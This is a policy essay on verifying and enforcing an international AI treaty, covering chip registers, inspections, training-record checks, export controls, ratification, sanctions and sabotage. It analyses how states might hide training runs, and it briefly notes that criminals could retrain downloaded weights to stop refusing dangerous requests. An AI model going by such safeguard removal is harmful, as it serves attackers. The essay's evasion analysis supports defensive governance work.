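MIRI's draft treaty would give each state 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and place it in a declared site. Each state would report the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update this information every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

Inspectors could compare these declarations with manufacturers' existing sales records, since few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. A state that declared fewer chips than its companies had bought would have to explain the difference. Smuggled chips and output from undeclared factories could still go uncounted. No international register of AI chips exists.

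Inspectors could then visit the declared sites and count the chips. They would recognise an undeclared data centre once inside, but they would first need to know where it was. If a party had credible information about a hidden site, it could request a challenge inspection, and the host would have to grant access within 24 hours of the council's approval. Nobody could remove 29,000 chips in that time, but a host could remove 16, which fit into two servers weighing about 130 kg each. The draft would therefore let foreign officials watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

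A more serious weakness is that the Executive Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so China or the United States could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the members of that treaty's own council vote against it. No international body has the right to inspect AI data centres in this way.

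Satellite monitoring doesn't require the host's permission and can detect the large buildings, electrical substations and waste heat of a site with more than 10,000 chips. Governments and companies already operate suitable satellites. But a satellite image cannot show whether a data centre is training a model or storing films. Aluminium smelters also use enormous amounts of power, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit them all to check for hidden data centres.

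A state might also hide chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. Earlier research had not seriously investigated this, and it was unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centers large enough to train frontier models.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they have to distinguish permitted work, such as answering customers' questions, from a banned training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the RAND research institute, describes several ways to do this.

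One way to check compliance is to test the developer's training records. Developers save copies of a model's weights at intervals during training. Inspectors could choose some intervals at random, repeat the declared training steps on a computer they trusted and see whether they arrived at the next saved copy. If the records for 5 per cent of the intervals were false, checking 60 intervals would give about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one.

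Developers already save such copies, but the check still has unsolved problems. The same calculation can give slightly different results on different runs, so inspectors have to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheat might learn to exploit that tolerance. The records may also be accurate but incomplete. To find missing work, inspectors could use power meters and other sensors to estimate how much computing a site had done, and compare the estimate with the total in its records.

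The lower the cap, the more accurate inspectors' estimates must be. A site with 29,000 chips can perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. If the estimates were accurate to within 5 per cent, the operator could hide 5 × 10^24 operations, five times MIRI's limit. The same error would matter little under a cap of 10^26.

Chips could also record the computations they perform. Some already have security features that check their software at start-up or encrypt data during processing. These features could eventually give inspectors the most precise evidence, but governments would have to trust the chips' designers and suppliers. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated that it would take two to five years to develop ideal features for resisting covert tampering by states. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress.

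Devices beside the chips might be easier to trust, because both sides could examine them before installation. Network taps would copy the data passing between chips so that inspectors could compare it with the declared work. Inspectors could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic between a data centre and the outside world without requiring both sides to trust the same processor. The recordings would provide raw evidence for later checks, but would not reveal undeclared data centres.

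Baker and colleagues think operators could probably evade checks on or beside chips until research makes substantial progress. They also studied only cases where thousands of chips run for months, while MIRI's draft would require monitoring clusters of as few as 17 chips.

### Intelligence, interviews and whistleblowers

A secret data centre needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Whistleblowers can reveal things that satellite images don't show, such as a small cluster in a military building or a false set of records. MIRI's draft would protect them from retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that stop them from reporting violations, and offer them and their families asylum. Inspectors could also interview researchers and look for contradictions in their accounts.

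These methods need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues regard them as the closest to ready. Their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A state could discourage reports by choosing a small team of committed staff and threatening their relatives. No international reporting channel or asylum scheme for AI whistleblowers exists yet.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, recruit agents and break into computers without the other state's consent. But they may refuse to reveal their sources, which makes it hard for other governments to check their claims. They also make mistakes. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq on the basis of intelligence about chemical and biological weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

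### How chip counting could become less reliable

Hidden clusters will become more useful as algorithms improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 29,000 chips 100 days to train would need about 120 chips for the same 100 days five years from now, and 16 chips just under seven years from now. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

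MIRI's draft treaty would ban or control research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, as well as the design of better AI chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough that monitoring them seems possible. But a new algorithm may be only a few pages of mathematics. A ban on publishing it would face a free speech challenge in the United States, where the Supreme Court has never decided whether similar restrictions on privately developed nuclear information are constitutional.

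Distributed training would let a developer split a training run among small sites. Training with 10^24 FLOP in 100 days takes about 290 chips, which would fit in 19 buildings holding at most 16 each. Under the draft, the buildings would count as one cluster if their chips worked together, but inspectors would still have to find them. Slow connections between buildings would raise the number of chips needed.

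In 2024 the company Prime Intellect showed that such training is possible on a modest scale by training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on computers spread across three continents. The model processed a trillion tokens, so training took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is six times the level at which MIRI's draft would require inspectors, but well below the level at which it would ban training.

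A training cap also does not limit inference, the computation used to run a model, even though models did better in UK AISI's hacking tests when given larger token budgets. A developer could also use permitted models to help discover better algorithms. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously speed up such research enough to matter. Once models did, inspectors would have to examine what people used them for, which would be far more intrusive than looking for large training runs.

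### What older agreements suggest

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Its inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, which, like advanced chips, are scarce and hard to produce. But nuclear work also leaves radioactive particles that inspectors may detect years later, while a finished AI training run leaves mainly digital files, which the owner can delete or copy.

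The agency has been less successful with undeclared activity. Before 1991 Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. States responded in 1997 with a protocol that gave the agency wider access in countries that accepted it. In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found from samples that the government had not declared all its plutonium work. North Korea refused a further inspection, left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the undeclared work, but other states could not make North Korea comply.

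The Chemical Weapons Convention has had more success with declared weapons. By July 2023 international inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Syria joined in 2013 and surrendered its declared stock, but investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, so even a strong inspection right may go unused if governments are reluctant to accuse one another.

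Sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Uppsala University (2026) points out. But chemical inspectors also have to consider purpose, because some substances, such as chlorine, are both industrial chemicals and weapons. Recruiting inspectors may be a greater difficulty. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Uppsala University, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

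The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Defectors, including the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989, gave the West its clearest account of the programme. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose government and commercial secrets.

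As in biology, small teams can do important AI research with equipment that has many legitimate uses. Large training runs, however, need thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could verify a treaty's limits on them more easily than limits on research.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had several advantages. A small number of companies made most of the chemicals, substitutes were becoming available, and members restricted trade with countries outside the agreement. A fund paid poorer countries' costs. The protocol could take effect only after 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals had ratified it. An AI treaty could use a similar rule based on states' share of advanced chips, so that it would not take effect for a few states while the main developers stayed outside.

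Scientists could also check compliance with the CFC ban from a distance. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in 2018 that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had unexpectedly risen. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Like the CFC industry, the AI industry is concentrated, and trade penalties are possible, but secret training releases nothing comparable into the air. States that gave up more capable models would also have no obvious substitute for them.

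### Inspection without exposing secrets

An inspector who reads a company's training code may remember a valuable idea without copying anything, and anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model. Governments also have reason to suspect inspectors of spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for its own intelligence gathering.

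Procedures can reduce this risk. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body's staff could examine code and data on site under supervision, and inspectors could not take storage devices away. Sensitive facilities might have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. In chemical weapons inspections, hosts may already cover equipment unrelated to the inquiry. But experts can remember what they saw, and a cheat could use confidentiality as an excuse to hide evidence.

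Ideally, a machine would examine the secret material and show inspectors only whether it complied. The two sides could jointly guard a small computer cluster that repeated parts of a training run and then erased the data. The computers needed are available, but Baker and colleagues list building such clusters as work still to be done.

Confidential computing, which protects data inside a processor while it is in use, is already on sale. In *TEE.fail* (2025), American researchers described how someone with physical access to a server could defeat leading versions with inexpensive equipment, and a state would have that access in any building it controls.

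A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove mathematically, without revealing a model or its data, that it had trained the model as declared. Producing such proofs is still far too slow for frontier training. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) that proving a single training step took 15 minutes for a model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models have many thousands of times more parameters and take a very large number of steps to train.

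Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem with warheads, whose designs are secret. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed equipment to measure classified nuclear material and show only a pass or fail result. The owner had to be sure that the equipment would not reveal the design, and inspectors had to be sure that the owner had not rigged the equipment. The partners built prototypes but never used them to verify an agreement.

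## Obstacles to enforcement across jurisdictions

Most powers to act on a violation apply only within the regulator's own jurisdiction. A regulator's ability to compel a test, see the evidence, stop a model or collect a fine depends on where the developer keeps its staff and money, and on whether the model stays on the developer's own servers.

The table shows who has each power over three example developers under the rules in force in December 2026: an American company that sells its model in the EU, a Chinese company that publishes its weights for anyone to download, and another American company that trains its next model in Malaysia.

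| Power | American developer selling in the EU | Chinese developer publishing weights | American developer training in Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel a test | European Commission | China, mainly for the content of public chatbots; the Commission, if the AI Act covers the model | The Commission, if the developer sells in the EU |
| See training records | The Commission, on request | China; the Commission may ask, if the Act covers the model | The Commission, if the developer sells in the EU |
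| Stop the model | The Commission, within the EU; the US Commerce Department, through export controls | China, before publication; nobody afterwards | The same two authorities; Malaysia could also close the data centre |
| Collect a fine | The Commission; California, for breaches of its own law | China; the Commission, if the developer has assets in the EU | The Commission, if the developer sells in the EU; California |

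### An American model on the European market

The EU has the strongest legal hold on foreign developers, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model in Europe, wherever it built the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* explains that a non-EU developer must appoint a representative in the EU before putting a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative must keep the technical documents for ten years. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office. Steptoe's *Obligations for Authorized Representatives of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) adds that the AI Office can question the representative as well as, or instead of, the developer.

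The representative may be a small service firm, and the Act's fines for breaches by model developers fall on the developer. The Commission therefore has little leverage over a developer with no assets or business in Europe. The large American developers have offices, bank accounts and customers in Europe, and courts in the member states can enforce the Commission's fines against their assets there. American courts traditionally refuse to enforce another country's fines, so the Commission could not expect to collect in California.

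A developer could also leave the European market. If a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earned a fifth of it in the EU, it would lose $4 billion a year by leaving, far more than the maximum fine of $600 million. If it earned 1 per cent there, it would lose only $200 million a year. Meta has already held some products back from the EU. In 2024 the licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models excluded individuals and companies based there.

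A developer's departure would end most of the Commission's leverage, but the developer's agents could still break into European networks from American servers.

### Weights that anyone can download

Chinese officials can stop a company in Hangzhou from publishing its model's weights, but nobody can recall the weights once they are published, because they are ordinary computer files that anyone can copy. The weights of DeepSeek-R1 take up about 700 gigabytes. They fit on one hard drive, and a fast office connection of one gigabit a second can transfer them in about an hour and a half. In March 2023 somebody leaked the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but copies kept circulating.

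Regulators can still make a published model harder to use by ordering platforms to delete it and cloud companies to stop running it. This would deter many casual users, since the largest models need a server with several expensive chips. But a criminal group that could afford such a server could run the model itself and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would cover modified copies of a model. According to the US House of Representatives text, they would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts "in concert or participation" with them. This wording might cover a platform that kept working with the developer after receiving notice, but probably not someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights.

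The bill might also apply only in part to the Chinese developer. It covers companies "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and publishing weights that Americans can download probably counts as deployment. But the US Supreme Court presumes that American statutes don't apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), it repeated that a general reference to foreign commerce is not enough. A court might therefore apply the bill to the model's release in the United States but not to its training in Hangzhou.

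The bill's spending test may leave another gap because it counts only money spent "in interstate or foreign commerce". In American law, foreign commerce usually means commerce with the United States. A Chinese developer that had spent $12 billion on Chinese staff, electricity and chips could argue that none of it counted. If a court agreed, the developer would not have to hire an auditor or a licensed assessor.

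Even if the developer lost these arguments, the US government might be unable to collect a fine. The July text does not require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States. An emergency order takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer, and formal service in China goes through the Chinese authorities, which can refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security. A company without American assets could ignore fines of $10 million a day, and the main constraint would be on where its executives could safely travel.

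The bill could even take away tools that work better against foreign companies. It would make an emergency order the only way for American officials to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, with no exception for foreign developers. Officials who wanted to keep a dangerous Chinese model off American cloud services would have to use an emergency order or give some other reason, such as espionage. Congress could solve this by adding an exception.

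The AI Act also leaves a gap, because it exempts developers of freely licensed open-weight models from appointing a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so its developer would be exempt unless the Commission designated the model. Regulators can more easily enforce the rules against European companies that build products on such models. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that retrains a model heavily enough takes on a developer's duties for the changes it makes.

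How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average gap was about three months. A year earlier it had estimated around a year, but with different measures, so the two figures don't prove that the gap narrowed. The newer estimate is more than a year old, and the gap in general ability may not match the gap in a particular dangerous skill.

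If the three-month estimate is roughly right, a rule that keeps a dangerous model on its developer's servers gives the public about three months before people can download a similar one. Software makers could use that time to repair flaws. To gain more time, the United States would need the cooperation of the countries where open-weight developers work.

A House bill introduced in October, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, MeriTalk reports. That might protect agencies from hidden flaws in the models, but it would not stop a foreign attacker from using them.

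### Training moved abroad

An American developer that trained its models in Malaysia but kept its headquarters in California would still be largely within reach of American enforcement. The FRONTIER Act would apply to a company that had trained a model above the threshold, and the July text doesn't specify where the training must happen. American judges could order executives to hand over records stored overseas. Congress settled a similar dispute about emails in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American service providers to produce data they control wherever they keep it.

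American inspectors would still need Malaysia's permission to enter the data centre or install monitoring equipment. The developer might also put the training in a subsidiary with no revenue. Because the July bill's definition of an affiliate does not clearly cover direct ownership, the subsidiary could claim to belong in the lowest tier, where developers do not have to hire an auditor.

If an AI developer left the United States entirely, the government could still threaten to shut it out of the American market, as the EU can with American developers today. The developer would also have to persuade its researchers to move and might lose government contracts. A yearly audit is unlikely to drive a developer away, but a ban on its most valuable research might.

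The US government has also given up one possible control over such moves. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration never enforced, included an export control on the weights of advanced models. A new rule abolished it in November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The Commerce Department can still restrict a particular model, as it did with Anthropic's in June.

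### When one law forbids what another requires

Most differences between national rules only create extra work. If thieves stole a model's weights, the developer might have to report it within five days under the EU's Code and within 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury. A developer could satisfy all three by reporting the theft to each regulator within 72 hours.

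One jurisdiction's rules on access to AI models can conflict with another's. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models. If the Commerce Department imposed similar controls while the European Commission was examining a model, Anthropic would have to break American law or refuse the Commission access. The Commission can fine a developer for refusing, though Anthropic could argue that it had no real choice.

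Chinese developers face a comparable problem. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement authorities without official approval. A Chinese developer might therefore need its government's permission to answer a request from the EU's AI Office, if Chinese officials decided that the office was such an authority.

Developers have a legitimate reason to resist giving their trade secrets to several governments, because an outside expert working for a regulator may later work for a competitor. The FRONTIER Act would let developers remove trade secrets from public reports, but its July text has no procedure for sharing the full reports with foreign regulators.

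Classified findings are even harder to share. If the National Security Agency found that a model could help design a nuclear weapon, it might tell the developer but forbid the developer to tell anyone abroad. The developer's report to the AI Office would then omit the model's most serious known risk, and European officials would have no way to know.

The Trump administration has also opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies. In February 2025 Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign taxes, fines and rules that he considered unfair to these companies. That December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States. Neither action was mainly about the AI Act, but both suggest that the first large fine on an American developer under the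 Act could start a trade dispute.

### Recognising foreign tests and regulators

Under mutual recognition, countries accept each other's tests. A developer could then avoid repeating the same test in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and scarce testers could examine more models. The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart already accept much of each other's certification work.

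That arrangement depends on trust, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX damaged that trust. The European agency reviewed Boeing's changes itself before letting the aircraft fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA did.

AI testers have less experience to build that trust on, and their methods differ. One institute might give a model 100 million tokens to attack a network while another allowed 2.5 million, and only the first might find that the attack succeeds. If every country had to accept either institute's verdict, developers would have reason to choose the less demanding one. Governments could instead share their test results and methods but decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. That would save much of the laboratory work without forcing them to agree on how much risk to accept.

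The International AI Organization proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues would certify whole countries, which goes further than accepting individual tests. The EU similarly decides which countries protect personal data well enough for companies to send it there freely. Its highest court struck down the arrangements for the United States in 2015 and again in 2020, largely because of American surveillance, and thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

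A certifying body may also be reluctant to fail a powerful country. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, found in 2016 that the United States did not comply with its standard on identifying the real owners of companies, but it has never put the United States on its public lists of countries with serious deficiencies. An AI body would face the same pressure when assessing the United States and China, the two countries whose certification would matter most. Even a good national system can also miss a developer that evades it, and a single such developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

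### Chips as leverage

Export controls can affect a Chinese developer that ignores American courts, because it still needs hardware. Most leading AI chips depend on American designs, software or manufacturing tools, and the United States uses this to claim authority over many chips made abroad.

For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy the most advanced chips under these controls appeared free to rent time on them in other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of the chips. On 19 November, a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended to close this rental gap took effect.

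Under the rule, suppliers need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain foreign companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another listed country, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a US government measure of chip power, which equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips according to a TechCrunch estimate in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

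If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips would take 39 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the training cap in MIRI's draft treaty, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore lets Chinese companies rent enough computing power to break MIRI's cap, but not enough to train a frontier model in a useful time. A company could also rent 700 chips at each of ten separate data centres for different experiments. If it used them all for one training run, officials would probably treat the data centres as linked and count all the chips together.

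The rule still applies after the chips arrive. An operator that starts serving a Chinese customer above the limit needs authorisation, and a supplier must treat an operator's failure to identify its customers as a warning sign. Operators that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. Operators' customer records could one day help treaty inspectors find out who is using large clusters.

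The rule may not survive a court challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not subject to its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered these services.

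The Megaspeed case suggests that enforcement can be slow even when officials have clear authority. Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped restricted chips reach China. Raj, in *Explained*, reports that the US investigation began in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped sales.

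Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz) reports that Alibaba, whose Singapore unit is on the same blacklist, denies ever diverting restricted chips. The department based the listings on a "significant risk" of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof that chips reached China. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a former export controls official, argued that the listing would have little effect because it omitted the provision covering chips made abroad. Other rules, including a new licence requirement for chips going to Singapore, may still block those sales.

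Other cases provide better evidence of smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in connection with a scheme to smuggle Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders can see so little of the trade. If 140,000 smuggled chips were all H100s in one data centre, they could reach 10^26 FLOP in three weeks, but they are probably spread among many buyers.

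American policy has also been inconsistent. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since halted shipments of its H200 chips to China. A revised bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely.

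The United States could waste the leverage that chips provide by selling them to China without requiring inspections, or by banning their sale permanently. In either case, Chinese leaders would have little reason to accept inspections in return for chips. A temporary restriction that would end when China accepted inspections would give them a better reason to negotiate, but its value would fall as Chinese manufacturers improved their own chips.

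Chip controls aimed at China would barely affect the American developer in Malaysia. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if their suppliers file monthly reports. The department would learn from those reports how many chips the developer had received, but not what it was training.

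### Pax Silica and China's objection

The United States is also trying to coordinate chip supply with other countries through Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025. On 15 November 2026 the State Department announced that the United States had signed a new declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. VOA reports that the signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology and to protect ports, energy supplies and computer networks.

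Shared customs and sales records could make smuggling harder, because a shipment often passes through several countries. But the declaration concerns supply chains and does not require anyone to test a model. Neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands has signed it, although TSMC (in Taiwan) and ASML (in the Netherlands) are the companies hardest to replace in chip production.

Membership doesn't exempt a country from American export controls. On the day of the announcement, BIS (2026) released its rule on remote access, which requires licences for many advanced chips going to Singapore. Holland & Knight report a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

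Asked about the declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed dividing countries along ideological lines or forming exclusive groups. The State Department had said at the launch that it aimed to reduce dependence on suppliers that could use their position to apply pressure, not to isolate any country. China's complaint is partly self-interested, since it wants the chips. But an arrangement that excludes China provides no way to inspect Chinese developers, and it may convince Chinese leaders that American safety proposals are meant to keep their country behind.

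### Making an American commitment last

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote in the new Congress, the 56 Democrats will need 11 Republicans to join them. If ten senators are absent, 60 votes will be enough. In 2012 a treaty on the rights of disabled people, modelled partly on American law, fell five votes short in the Senate, with 61 in favour and 38 against.

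Presidents can avoid that vote by making an executive agreement, but their successors can leave it just as easily. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026. An AI developer deciding whether to build a data centre would have to plan for limits that might change with the next election.

Congress could instead approve an agreement as an ordinary law. Senate Democrats would then normally need four Republican votes rather than 11, though the president could still veto it. Congress would probably have to pass a law in any case, since an international agreement does not usually impose detailed duties on American companies by itself.

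Senate approval also does not guarantee that the United States will stay in a treaty. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, but in December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice, without asking the Senate first, that the country would leave it. Congress has since tried to prevent a similar withdrawal from NATO with a 2023 law that forbids presidents to leave the alliance without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AI law could include a similar clause, although the courts have never settled whether Congress can bind a president in this way.

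### States that stay out, and military exemptions

A treaty does not bind a state that refuses to join. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. Developers might move to a country outside an AI treaty, and its government might welcome them for the jobs and tax revenue. Members could make such a move much harder if they controlled the supply of chips, so a treaty would need to include the main chip-producing countries as well as the countries where the main AI developers are based.

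Governments also tend to exempt their own security work. The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the FRONTIER Act excludes risks from lawful US government activity. Such an exemption may be tolerable in a law about consumer products, but it would defeat a treaty that capped training, because a state could move a forbidden training run to a military data centre. The resulting model could do the same things as one trained by a company.

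Unless the treaty exempted military AI, the armed forces would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most secret sites. Negotiators could limit inspections there to readings from sealed instruments that measure power use or count chips. Either side might still refuse, especially if it believed that AI would decide the next war.

### Sanctions, sabotage and force

The UN Security Council can order every member state to impose sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. Neither would allow sanctions against itself, so other countries would have to organise them without the Council.

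Sanctions often fail even against targets much weaker than the countries imposing them. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Gary Hufbauer and colleagues judged about a third of the cases they studied at least partly successful. Robert Pape re-examined an earlier edition's data in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997) and accepted only 5 of its 40 claimed successes. Large economies can also retaliate. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need for motors and weapons. China and the United States then agreed to a truce that eased restrictions on both sides.

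Sabotage appeals to some writers because it does not require a vote or the target state's cooperation. MIRI's draft treaty would permit it as a last resort, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to threaten it even without a treaty. A cyberattack could corrupt a training run or damage a data centre's cooling system without killing anyone.

Sabotage and strikes on nuclear programmes have had mixed results. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and continued. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much larger effort to build a weapon. An attack on a data centre could similarly push a government to hide its next one underground and split the work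 among several sites.

The most serious objection to attacking data centres is the risk of escalation. A nuclear-armed state might treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war, particularly if the centre also served its armed forces. Even a cyberattack could spread to systems the attacker did not mean to damage. States that expected sabotage would also be more likely to retaliate for an AI agent's accidental intrusion, the kind of mistake the planned channel between Washington and Beijing is meant to prevent.

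Supporters of using force to enforce a treaty reply that a state which believed artificial superintelligence would kill everyone might attack regardless of the treaty's terms. In their view, agreed rules would at least make such an attack more predictable. A treaty could require evidence, a warning and time to comply before any member attacked. But that time would also let the accused state copy its model's weights to another site, where they would survive a strike on the original data centre.
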